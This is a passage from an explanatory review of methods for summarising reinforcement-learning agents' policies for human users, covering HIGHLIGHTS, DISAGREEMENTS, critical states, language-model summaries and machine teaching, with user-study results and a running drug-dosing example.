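A program usually chooses states by running the agent in a simulator and selecting some of the situations that come up. It can select a fixed number of states or look for the shortest summary that covers enough of the agent's behaviour. It may choose a state because a mistake there would have serious consequences, because the state differs from those already chosen, because the agent meets it often, or because two agents would act differently in it. If the program considered only how serious mistakes would be, a summary of a search-and-rescue robot might repeatedly show it escaping collapses. A more varied summary would also show how the robot deals with fire, poor visibility and victims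 scattered over a wide area. A program can also choose examples from which a reader could reconstruct the agent's whole policy, but this requires assumptions about how people generalise.

Amir and colleagues also suggest asking people to program their own strategies for the same task. If someone's program treats two situations differently, that person presumably thought the difference mattered, so a summary should probably cover both.

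An agent's state may consist of raw sensor data, which is hard for people to interpret. The operator of a rescue robot would rather see a map that shows where buildings are likely to collapse. But a simplified view can leave out something the agent responds to. If a summary of the dosing agent showed blood pressure but not kidney function, the agent would seem to give different doses in identical situations.

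The right interface depends on the agent. Short video clips suit a car or a robot, while charts and text suit an agent that gives investment advice. Amir and colleagues also want users to be able to ask for more, such as the riskiest situations or what a robot would do in a rescue they describe.

Saulières counted 29 works on policy summaries up to 2024. Thirteen show short sequences of behaviour, eight show individual critical states, six measure how much each input influences the agent's choices, and only two compare agents.

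### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses what to show

HIGHLIGHTS is a program that picks the moments at which an agent's choice matters most. It gives every state an importance score, which is the difference between the Q-values of the best and worst actions available there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

For example, a car's choice between two streets hardly matters if both lead to the destination in about the same time. Taking the right motorway exit matters more, because missing it may cause a long delay.

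The program builds the summary while the agent runs:

1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the agent's current state.
2. As long as the summary has free places, it adds the state. Amir and Amir used five places.
3. Once the summary is full, it adds a state only if that state is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it then removes.
4. For each state it adds, it saves a clip of what happened just before and after, so that viewers can make sense of the decision. Each clip in the experiments covered 40 states, 10 of which came after the important one.
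5. After adding a state, it considers no others for a while (50 states in the experiments), so that the clips do not overlap.

The program stops after a fixed number of simulations (50 in the experiments). It only needs to store the current summary and the last few dozen states, not the whole recording.

If the most important moments all look alike, a viewer learns little more from five clips than from one. Amir and Amir therefore made a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which changes step 3. It compares each new state only with the state in the summary that most resembles it, and replaces that state if the new one is more important.

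In an invented run of the dosing agent, the summary has two places and the program does not skip any states. The agent meets four patients in this order:

| State | Patient | Q, low dose | Q, medium dose | Q, high dose | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Healthy kidneys, pressure in range | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 1 |
| B | Weak kidneys, pressure in range | 8 | 2 | −20 | 28 |
| C | Weak kidneys, high pressure | 7 | 1 | −15 | 22 |
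| D | Healthy kidneys, pressure too low | 6 | 0 | −6 | 12 |

Both versions begin with A and B, because there is room for them. When C arrives, the plain version compares it with A, the least important state in the summary, and replaces A. D scores lower than both B and C, so the final summary is B and C.

The diverse version compares C with B instead, because both patients have weak kidneys. C is less important than B, so the program leaves it out. It then compares D with A, because both patients have healthy kidneys, and replaces A with D. The final summary is B and D.

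A doctor would learn much more from the diverse summary than from the plain one. The plain summary shows her two sensible low doses for patients with weak kidneys. The diverse summary shows the agent giving the drug even to a patient whose blood pressure is already too low, which is the design fault described earlier.

However, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does not guarantee variety. If the agent had met the patients in the order B, C, A, D, the first two would have filled the summary. Neither A nor D is more important than B or C, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would also have kept B and C.

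### The Pacman experiments

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with agents that play Pacman, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, respectively.

Participants watched summaries of two agents, without the scores, and chose the agent they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents each time they picked the better one. In the first experiment, 40 people watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play. In the second, 48 people watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, and random clips.

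| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 1 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 2 | 4.2 |

The odds are the number of right choices divided by the number of wrong ones. If half of the people who saw random clips chose correctly, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that about 70% did so with HIGHLIGHTS, and a ratio of 5.15 would mean about 84%.

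Participants who saw clips from the start of play were particularly bad at picking the better agent, even when choosing between the best and the worst. Amir and Amir think this is because the best agent took more risks early on. One participant predicted that its game would end first because of its "risky turns". Someone who gives up on a new agent after watching it for a few minutes could be making the same mistake.

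In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the choice between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Participants struggled to tell the two weakest agents apart with any summary, and could easily tell the best agent from the worst even with random clips. The second experiment found an advantage over random clips for all three pairs of agents.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than the plain version only for the two weakest agents. Participants who saw its summaries of this pair often mentioned a clip of a ghost catching the weaker agent, or of the stronger agent eating ghosts. With the plain summaries, people did worse on this pair than in the first experiment, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV still had an advantage when the researchers combined the data.

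In the second experiment, participants made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

These experiments tested whether people could tell which agent was better overall. An operator supervising a particular agent needs to know what it will do in a given situation, a harder question that the experiments did not address.

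### When the importance score goes wrong

The importance score uses the agent's own Q-values, so a poor agent may misjudge which states matter. Suppose the dosing agent never learned that high doses harm patients with weak kidneys, and its Q-values in state B were 8, 8.5 and 9. It would give the high dose, and the state's importance would be 1 instead of 28. The summary would probably leave out the most dangerous thing the agent does.

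This is the method's most serious weakness, because users most need a warning about bad agents. It may also help explain why participants found HIGHLIGHTS summaries significantly more helpful than the alternatives only for the best agent. Amir and Amir think the reason may be that the other two agents had less accurate Q-values or fewer skills to show. They suggest combining importance scores from several agents, which would help if some of them had learned what the summarised agent had not.

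The score also depends on the worst available action, even if no agent would ever take it. If the dosing agent had a fourth option of giving ten times the normal dose, almost every state would look important. Later researchers used scores that are less sensitive to this. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value from the best one. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, ran HIGHLIGHTS with a score that subtracts the second-best Q-value. For the four patients, the three scores are:

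| State | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 28 | 11.3 | 6 |
| C | 22 | 9.3 | 6 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The first score measures the harm from the worst possible mistake, the second measures the average harm from acting at random, and the third measures the harm from the smallest mistake. Patients B, C and D are equally important on the third score, although a high dose would be far more dangerous for B than for D. For a drug that can kill, the first score seems the most relevant, as long as every listed action is realistic.

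A summary also doesn't show how often its situations occur. Participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, and Amir and Amir conclude that summaries should show users how likely each situation is. Very rare situations may be missing altogether, because an importance score can only select states that the agent met in the simulations. If a dangerous situation occurs in one simulation out of 100, there is a 60% chance that it will not occur in any of the 50 simulations.

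### Critical states as a test of the agent

Because these scores reflect the agent's own judgement, Huang and colleagues use them to show the user the agent's *critical states*, where its Q-values indicate that the choice of action matters a great deal. The user can then compare these states with her own idea of what matters.

In one example, a self-driving car's critical states are a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing, and the car stops in all three. One user refuses to ride in it because it stops unnecessarily at empty crossings. Another accepts the car but notices that the list omits pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing, so she plans to take over if she sees one.

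The second user follows a simple rule. She can ignore situations in which the car's choice doesn't matter to her. When the choice does matter, she can leave the car in control if the list shows it doing the right thing, but she should take over if the situation is not on the list.

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its best Q-value exceeds the average by more than a set threshold. They also give a definition that doesn't use Q-values, in which a state is critical if the agent's choice of action there has low *entropy* (randomness), meaning that it strongly prefers a few actions. This second definition works only if training rewards the agent for acting randomly when its choice makes little difference. Otherwise, the agent may settle on one action in each state, and every state will look critical.

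In the first of two experiments, 72 people learned about an agent that plays Pong, a simple table tennis video game. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand, with at most one error each. A sixth group learned only that the agent won 95% of the time. Participants then said whether they would take over from the agent in various situations.

People reacted strongly when they saw the agent take a wrong action. They trusted it less and were more likely to take over. But when the set left out a critical state or included an unnecessary one, their ratings did not fall significantly, and they were at most slightly more likely to take over. Nearly half of those who saw a faultless set still took over unnecessarily in critical situations.

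Missing states are the greatest concern. If an agent does not recognise a danger, that danger will be missing from its critical states, and the method relies on the user to notice. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may have given the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple, but a missing state should also be easier to spot in Pong than in city traffic.

In the second experiment, 60 people judged two trained agents that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. The better agent crashed once every 700 steps on average and the weaker one once every 640, but the weaker one also failed in some simple situations. The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's driving, took the most critical 10%, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and showed some participants the most critical state from each group. Other participants saw either a one-minute recording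 or a random selection of states.

People who had seen the critical states said they would take over from the weaker agent significantly more often than from the better one. Neither of the other groups made this distinction. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

However, people who had seen the critical states were also less willing than the others to take over from either agent in critical situations. This is reasonable for the better agent but could be dangerous for the weaker one, which failed in simple traffic. The summary helped people rank the two agents, but it may also have made them too willing to trust the weaker one.

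Huang and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method must know the task well and guess which other states the agent considers critical. A driver who sees ten states, none with a cyclist, can't tell whether the agent fails to recognise that cyclists matter, the simulator contained no cyclists, or the method chose a state without a cyclist to represent a group that included states with cyclists.

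### Showing where two agents disagree

A hospital choosing between two versions of the dosing agent could watch a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. But if both versions are fairly good, they may rate the same states as important and act the same way in them, so the two summaries will look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere. Amitai and Amir wrote a program called DISAGREEMENTS to solve this problem.

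The program runs one agent as the leader and, at every step, checks what the other agent would do. When their actions would differ, it lets the second agent choose its own actions for a few steps and records what happens. It then returns the second agent to the point of disagreement, and both continue with the leader's actions. After several simulations, the agents swap roles, because the leader's actions determine which situations come up.

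The agents usually disagree far too often to show every case, and some disagreements hardly matter. For example, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right, and both end up in the same place. The program therefore compares the states the agents reach a few steps after they separate. It puts both agents' Q-values on a common scale from 0 to 1, adds the two agents' estimates of each final state's value, and ranks the disagreement by the difference between the two totals.

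This ranking has a drawback when the agents have different goals. Suppose one car's reward function favours speed and another's favours safety. The fast car assigns a value of 0.9 to its own final state and 0.1 to the safe car's, and the safe car does the reverse. The two values for each state add up to 1, so the program gives the disagreement an importance of zero. But a buyer choosing between speed and safety may need to see exactly this disagreement.

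In their first experiment, Amitai and Amir used three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The agents' average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. The 74 participants compared the agents in pairs. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and the other saw both agents together in a DISAGREEMENTS summary. The DISAGREEMENTS group was significantly better at identifying the stronger agent in all three pairs.

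The HIGHLIGHTS group had trouble even with the best agent, which scored twice as much as the others. Some participants thought it was indecisive, apparently because one of its five clips showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs. The DISAGREEMENTS group could see what another agent did in the same situation. But the two groups' videos differed in layout as well as the choice of states, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing both agents on one screen.

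In the second experiment, 45 people compared agents driving on a simulated motorway and judged which showed more of a particular trait. The agents had been rewarded for different things, such as speed, distance from other cars or keeping to the right. For one pair, participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane, although it had no reward for driving there. On a question about the other pair, they did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly, because one agent's clips showed it driving unusually fast in an empty lane.

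People had no clear preference between the two kinds of summary and were equally confident with both. In the Frogger experiment, confidence also did not differ significantly between groups, although one group was much more accurate.

A few clips can therefore mislead viewers by coincidence, whichever method selects them. DISAGREEMENTS also cannot reveal errors that both agents make. If both versions of the dosing agent give a drug to patients whose pressure is too low, a summary of their differences will not show the hospital this error.

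The same method could help people when an agent they already use is updated. A summary of where the old and new versions act differently would show them which of their expectations are out of date. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studied a related problem in a simple grid world, where participants gave an agent feedback and then judged updated versions of its policy. The study compared ways of demonstrating the updates.

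### Summaries written by a language model

Viewers of clips have to work out the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe the pattern in words. Their system, SySLLM, first runs the agent and turns each step into text describing what the agent can see and what it does, such as turning left. It then gives these records to the model with a description of the task and asks for a summary of the agent's policy.

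Language models can produce a different summary each time, so SySLLM generates ten. It measures how similar they are in meaning and ranks them by distance from the average. The closest ones tend to be too general and the furthest too specific, so it selects the fifth.

The researchers tested SySLLM mainly on agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, using records of 50 runs for each agent. One agent had to unlock a door but could see only nearby squares. According to its summary, it kept to the wall on its right, moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned. A viewer would have to watch several clips to notice this habit.

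To check the summaries, the researchers asked graduate students with experience of training such agents to watch about two minutes of video and write their own. SySLLM's summaries contained 84% of the experts' points (its *recall*), counting partial matches as half. The experts also judged the points in SySLLM's summaries that they had not made themselves, and overall they supported 84% of its points (its *precision*). All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls. Invented details like this are a general problem with text from language models.

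These scores are encouraging but hard to interpret. SySLLM used 50 runs but the experts saw only two minutes of video, so a claim they rejected may have been true of behaviour they did not see. The experts also agreed with each other only 70% of the time. One wrong point out of six could be serious if it told a nurse which patients the agent treats safely.

The researchers recruited 200 people for the user study and analysed the answers of 192. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a SySLLM text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of it. They rated the text summary higher on every measure, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's behaviour.

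The second task tested what participants had understood. Each received either text or video summaries and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. On the question about the short-sighted agent, those who had read the text were significantly more confident.

The text was therefore more popular, but there is no evidence that it helped people recognise an agent better. This may be partly because the three agents (an efficient one, a short-sighted one and one that acted at random) were quite different. A harder test might have shown a difference between the two kinds of summary, as the hardest pair did in the Pacman experiments.

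Participants' comments suggest another reason for caution. Several liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, and one thought it revealed the "code that the agent is using". But the language model had only a record of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gave was a guess, which readers took for a fact about how the agent worked.

The 2026 version of *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues) describes a system that splits records too long for the language model into parts, summarises each part, then summarises the summaries. Users need to know about rare failures, but these summaries could easily omit a failure that occurred only once.

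Admoni (2026) warns in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that such summaries become harder to check against the agent's behaviour as they become more abstract and fluent. A video clip at least shows something the agent really did, even if the choice of clip is misleading.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which a language model interprets the user's question but an ordinary program summarises the numerical data. Another step turns the explanation into rules that can run in place of the agent, so that researchers can test how well the rules perform. In one of the test environments, they performed slightly worse than the agent. This is a useful check, but the method concentrates on the states that occur most often, so an accurate summary of the dosing agent could still omit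 a patient who is about to faint.

### Letting users ask their own questions

A fixed summary may not cover the situation a user cares about. A doctor on a kidney ward would want to see more patients with weak kidneys, whatever their importance scores. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers such requests in ordinary language. A team of five language-model agents interprets the question, chooses an explanation tool, and writes and checks any code it needs. Users can ask which readings influenced a decision, what the agent predicts will happen, or what would have happened if it had behaved differently. The researchers tested the system on a standard control problem with four connected tanks of liquid.

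Interactive systems like this solve a different problem from summaries. They let a doctor ask about a fault she already suspects, such as the agent mishandling patients with weak kidneys. If she has never thought of the possibility, she needs a summary to find out what to ask about.

A summary can also be a diagram. *CausalXRL* (2026) draws an agent's strategy in a video game as a network of causes and effects, which users can explore. In a small test, people who used it predicted the agent's behaviour correctly in 8 cases out of 8, compared with 4 out of 8 in a control group. The paper presents these results as exploratory, and the test was too small to show how large the benefit is. But unlike the Pacman, Frogger and SySLLM experiments, it measured prediction directly.

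When several agents work together, separate summaries can mislead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that what each agent is most likely to do individually may not be what the group is most likely to do. For example, two hospital robots may each usually go straight into a lift that has room for only one. Separate summaries would show both robots entering, and staff would not learn that the second one waits in the corridor and blocks the way.

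Agents built from language models may have no Q-values, so they need different methods. A written summary needs only a record of what the agent did, so SySLLM's approach could be adapted to them. *AgentGUI* (2026) instead offers an interface for following and steering such an agent during a long task. In a test of the interface, eight people were given recordings of agents doing research tasks, such as training an image classifier. The test measured how quickly and accurately they could answer questions about what the agent had done, how it had spent its time and what it had produced. Being able to answer such questions is useful to someone who has to check finished work, but a user who wants to know what the agent will do with the next task still has to infer this from examples of what it did before.

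## How do people work out from a few examples what an agent will do next?

A summary shows a few of an agent's decisions, and the reader has to work out the rest. Two readers can draw different conclusions from the same examples. Suppose two doctors see the dosing agent treat three patients with healthy kidneys. It gives a high dose for very high pressure, a medium dose for high pressure and a low dose for pressure in range. The doctors might then predict different doses for a patient with very high pressure and weak kidneys, because none of the examples shows a patient with weak kidneys.

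The first doctor looks for the most similar patient and expects a high dose. The second reasons that the agent is trying to bring pressure into range without lowering it too far. She knows that weak kidneys clear the drug slowly, so she correctly expects a medium dose. But if the patient's pressure is too low, the first doctor correctly expects a low dose by copying the nearest example, while the second wrongly expects the agent to withhold the drug because she does not know that it can't.

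People predict an agent's actions from examples in two ways, which researchers name after machine learning methods. In *imitation learning*, a person predicts the agent's action from its actions in similar states, without assuming anything about its goal, so they need examples that resemble the new case. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they infer the agent's reward function from its behaviour and use it to predict actions. This can work with less similar examples, but they have to know which actions the agent can take and what those actions lead to.

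### Evidence from psychology

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by running planning backwards. They consider what someone with each possible goal would do, and favour the goals that make the observed actions likely:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

For example, a doctor might think a dosing agent is equally likely to be cautious or bold. She then sees it give a low dose to a patient with high blood pressure and weak kidneys. If a cautious agent would do this 90% of the time and a bold one 30%, the probability that the agent is cautious rises from 50% to 75%. If the patient's blood pressure had been in range, both kinds of agent would have given a low dose, so seeing one would not have helped her tell which kind it was.

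To test the theory, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of an "alien" moving through a maze with three marked goals. At various points, participants rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each goal. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to one goal. When the alien walked around the wall instead, people rated another goal nearly twice as likely as the one the short cut led to.

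The best version of the planning model, which allowed the alien to change its goal on the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, but a simple rule based on the alien's latest movement reached 0.96. The planning model did better mostly in a few cases where the latest step fitted two goals equally well and people took the earlier path into account. The researchers also told participants that the aliens were intelligent and showed them the possible goals, which is help that users of real agents lack.

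The evidence for copying is less direct. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, argued that the brain has two systems for choosing actions. A "model-based" system works out the consequences of an action step by step. A "model-free" system stores only how valuable each action has been, so it chooses quickly but adjusts slowly when circumstances change.

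Daw and colleagues proposed that whichever system is more certain about an action's value takes control. Their theory accounts for experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food. When researchers made the food less attractive, for instance by feeding the rats beforehand, moderately trained rats pressed less, but rats with long training on a single lever kept pressing.

This theory concerns an animal's own choices, but Lage and colleagues suggested that people may do something similar when they predict what others will do. They also cited a theory that people classify new objects by their similarity to ones they remember. However, people do not always copy what they see. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes experiments where children watched an adult pull apart a barbell-shaped object by hand. Children who could not grip the ends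 of an oversized version held one end between their knees, so they had understood the goal and found their own way to reach it.

### Choosing examples as a teacher would

HIGHLIGHTS selects the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most, but doesn't account for how a reader will generalise from them. In *machine teaching*, a program starts with an assumed model of how the reader learns and searches for examples that would teach her how the agent behaves.

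Ideally, the program would ask a real person what she believed after each example. As Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues point out in *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, a set of slides about their work, it is hard to question people at every step. The program therefore uses a computer model of the reader instead. Lage and colleagues express the aim as follows:

max over T of ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*), subject to |T| = k

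T is the summary, a set of k states with the agent's action in each. M is the model of the reader, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that this reader would reconstruct from the summary. The agent's real policy is π\*, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. The program looks for the k examples from which the assumed reader would reconstruct a policy as similar as possible to the agent's real one.

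In the earlier run of the dosing agent, the plain HIGHLIGHTS summary showed two patients with weak kidneys, one with blood pressure in range and one with high blood pressure. Both received a low dose. A reader who copies these examples would expect a low dose for everyone, which is correct in three of the six states she has not seen. She would do better if the summary instead showed two other patients with weak kidneys, one with very high pressure who gets a medium dose and one whose pressure is too low who gets a low dose. She would then be right in four of the other six states, if she gives one step in blood pressure the same weight as a difference in kidney function.

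Someone who infers an agent's goals from its actions might learn more from the HIGHLIGHTS summary. For example, a low dose for a patient with high blood pressure is a sign that the agent's reward function penalises low blood pressure heavily.

### Teaching people a car's priorities

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) used this approach to teach people the priorities of a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward function combined five features, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. The researchers generated 21,216 motorway situations, each with one other car. Most revealed little about the car's priorities, because a car with nothing in its way drives much the same whatever they are. A car that speeds up to merge in front of another reveals more.

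The program assumed that people infer the agent's reward function, meaning the priorities that guide its behaviour. One version assumed that they do this perfectly, ruling out any priorities that would have produced even a slightly different path. A single example was enough to teach such a person. Five other versions allowed for human error, for instance by assuming that people cannot tell similar paths apart.

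Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations and chose, from four options, the path they thought best matched the car's driving style. Their score also depended on their confidence, so a confident mistake lowered it more than a hesitant one.

People who saw more examples did not do better (the correlation was 0.03). The most successful version assumed that people confuse paths that lie close together, and its examples led to significantly better scores than the perfect reader's single example. Most of the other versions made little difference. Because the researchers identified the best version after seeing the scores, some of its advantage may have been luck. In a follow-up, that version did not significantly outperform eight random examples.

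The researchers then noticed that people did worse on merging if they had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one than if they had seen neither. They tended to think that the car would always do what they had seen it do. Huang and colleagues changed the program so that its examples also covered every strategy the car used. People did better with these examples than with random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Random examples that covered every strategy did not significantly beat the ordinary random ones.

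Someone who inferred the car's goals perfectly would not have made this mistake, because they would have understood that the same priorities can lead a car to merge in front in one situation and behind in another. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the car's behaviour directly, which is closer to copying than to inferring its goals.

People may also have assumed that the examples were complete. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes models in which a teacher chooses information with the learner in mind, and the learner takes this into account when interpreting it. Someone who thinks a teacher chose the examples could reasonably conclude that the car never merges behind, since a good teacher would have shown it doing so.

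### What happens when a summary suits the wrong reader

Huang's program was built on the assumption that everyone predicts an agent's behaviour by working out its goals. Lage and colleagues tested what happens when an assumption like this is wrong, first with simulated people, some of whom worked out goals and some of whom did not.

The copying reader treats states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and uses the actions in the examples to predict actions in neighbouring states. The program built this reader's summary one state at a time, each time adding the state that left the fewest prediction errors in the other states. The goal reader finds a reward function that fits the examples, then plans with it to predict what the agent will do. For this reader, the program chose short sequences of behaviour that ruled out as many wrong reward functions as possible.

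The researchers used three tasks: a grid of 81 coloured tiles, in which each of the five colours had its own reward; a small Pacman maze with one pellet and one ghost; and the HIV simulator. The simulated readers nearly always predicted the agent's actions best from a summary made for their own way of reasoning, and usually did much worse with the other kind. The main exception was Pacman, where the goal reader did equally well with both kinds of summary.

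When each kind of reader had the right summary, the copying reader was more accurate in the HIV and Pacman tasks, while the goal reader was more accurate in the grid, where the rewards for five colours explain everything the agent does.

Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary of either the grid agent or the HIV agent, did a practice round, and then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The HIV summary had 12 examples, each showing six blood-test results as a bar chart, along with the treatment the agent chose. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and tests. The table shows the share of predictions that were correct.

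| Task | Who made the predictions | Summary for copying readers | Summary for goal readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV (25% by chance) | Simulated copying reader | 67% | 33% |
| HIV | Simulated goal reader | 33% | 78% |
| HIV | People | 45% | 33% |
| Grid (20% by chance) | Simulated copying reader | 78% | 11% |
| Grid | Simulated goal reader | 22% | 100% |
| Grid | People | 38% | 37% |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the copying summary, but only by about one more correct answer out of nine. When the researchers asked participants how they had made their predictions, 78% described looking for similar cases, and only one person out of 72 described reasoning from what a treatment was meant to achieve.

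In the grid, the type of summary made no difference. About 27% of participants described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, and 15% described copying. The other answers were too vague to classify. People who inferred a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who copied.

This gap does not prove that people should look for goals. Participants chose their own method, and anyone who noticed that the agent was heading for blue squares could both report a goal and get most of the answers right. The comparison also involved only 31 people. Some other participants wrongly inferred that the agent's goal was the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to colour.

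### Why people got most of the treatment questions wrong

Even with the better summary, people got 55% of the HIV questions wrong. They had not forgotten the examples, which stayed on the screen.

People made mistakes partly because the examples left much of the agent's policy undetermined. The simulated copying reader also got a third of the questions wrong, even though it compared all six blood tests consistently. People did worse, probably because they judged similarity differently. Some compared the heights of individual bars, others compared their order or the chart's overall shape, and one participant "basically gave up".

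Participants in the HIV task also had little chance of inferring the agent's goal, because they did not know which test results were good or how the drugs affected those results. Lage and colleagues' slides show only question marks where the HIV agent's reward should be. In Pacman, by contrast, anyone can guess that the agent should eat pellets and avoid ghosts.

The questions were also harder than average, because the researchers chose states where the agent used its four treatments about equally often. Across all the states outside the summary, the simulated copying reader was right 89% of the time. People might also have done better with a typical series of patients, but mostly because they would have seen more of the agent's usual treatments. They would still have had trouble predicting when it would do something unusual.

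Doctors know what drugs do, so they might predict a real prescribing agent better than these participants could. But they may also assume the agent shares their goals. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to describe what was happening as an agent learned to cross a frozen lake. Observers could think the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety.

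An agent for real treatment decisions, such as the AI Clinician, also uses far more information and has many more possible actions than the HIV agent. A doctor who finds nothing wrong with a dozen of its decisions may still not know what it will do for the next patient. Before she supervises it, a hospital could ask her to predict its decisions in new cases. These should include cases where a wrong prediction would be dangerous, because an overall score like Lage's counts harmless and fatal mistakes equally.

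### Adapting the examples to the reader

Because people reason differently even about the same task, Lage and colleagues recommended involving the reader in the choice of examples. Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, trained a program to choose each explanation based on the person's current mental model. Their results suggest that, over a series of explanations, this may work better than choosing them at random.

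In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) went further by testing people during the lesson. In one example, a delivery robot's reward function penalises crossing mud as much as making three moves. The robot first takes a two-move detour around some mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two moves. A viewer might think that the robot always avoids mud, so the next example shows it driving straight through when the detour would take four moves.

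The program then asks the viewer to predict the robot's path in a new situation. If she is wrong, it shows her the right answer and another example aimed at her mistake, then tests her again. Throughout the lesson, it keeps a large set of reward functions that she might think the robot has, and gives more weight to those that fit the examples she has seen and the answers she has given.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and taught them about agents in two tasks. They measured *regret*, the reward an agent would lose if it acted as the person predicted. A small mistake therefore counts for less than a large one, unlike in Lage's study.

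| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of examples | 0.42 |
| Examples, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Examples, tests, corrections and extra teaching after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full method reduced regret by 43% compared with the fixed examples, and most of the gain came from the harder task. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. All three groups had the same median number of examples and tests, so the improvement did not come from longer lessons. But people taught with the full method did not feel they understood the agent any better.

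The method depends on viewers reasoning from the agent's goals. Lee and colleagues told participants which features affected the reward, so they only had to work out how much each one mattered. Few people in Lage's HIV task could have used such lessons, because most did not reason from goals at all. An earlier paper by Lee's team, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also found no benefit from introducing the features gradually, although its measure of question difficulty did match how well people answered. A related method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also chooses examples to convey the reward, but it had not yet been tested on people.

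In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) describe a program that starts with a list of policies a user might think the agent follows, rather than assuming that she infers a goal. It asks her what the agent will do in a few situations, chosen to best show which policy she has in mind, and then picks examples to move her towards the agent's real policy. A controlled study with 30 people supported this personalised approach. The researchers also found that a written description of the robot's objectives was not enough to give people correct beliefs about its behaviour.

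This approach could suit a prescribing agent, whose users may reason in either way, but the list has to include the mistakes users actually make. A doctor might believe that the dosing agent withholds the drug when pressure is too low. If the developers have not anticipated this belief, no policy on the list will match it, and the program may use the lesson to correct a mistake she has not made.

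## Do explanations help people predict agents and work with them?

Good teaching can improve people's predictions of an agent, as Lee's delivery-robot lessons did, but explanations are supposed to improve more than prediction. Researchers have also measured whether people like an explanation, whether they rely on the agent appropriately, and whether a person and an agent do better together than either would alone. Researchers can easily measure one of these four outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

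Suppose a nurse who supervises the dosing agent gets a new explanation screen. She may like it because it is short and clear, but still be unable to predict what the agent will do for her next patient. If the screen teaches her to predict every dose, she will know that the agent gives a low dose to a patient whose pressure is too low. But she will stop that dose only if she also knows that the patient should get no drug.

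Even appropriate reliance does not guarantee better joint results. If the nurse and the agent find the same patients difficult, she has no better dose to offer when she steps in. If she needs a minute to read the screen for each patient, the ward may lose more from the delay than it gains from her corrections. The nurse can be useful without predicting the agent's doses. In the earlier example with 1,000 decisions, the user only had to recognise the group of patients in which the agent often failed.

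### Describing an agent and predicting it

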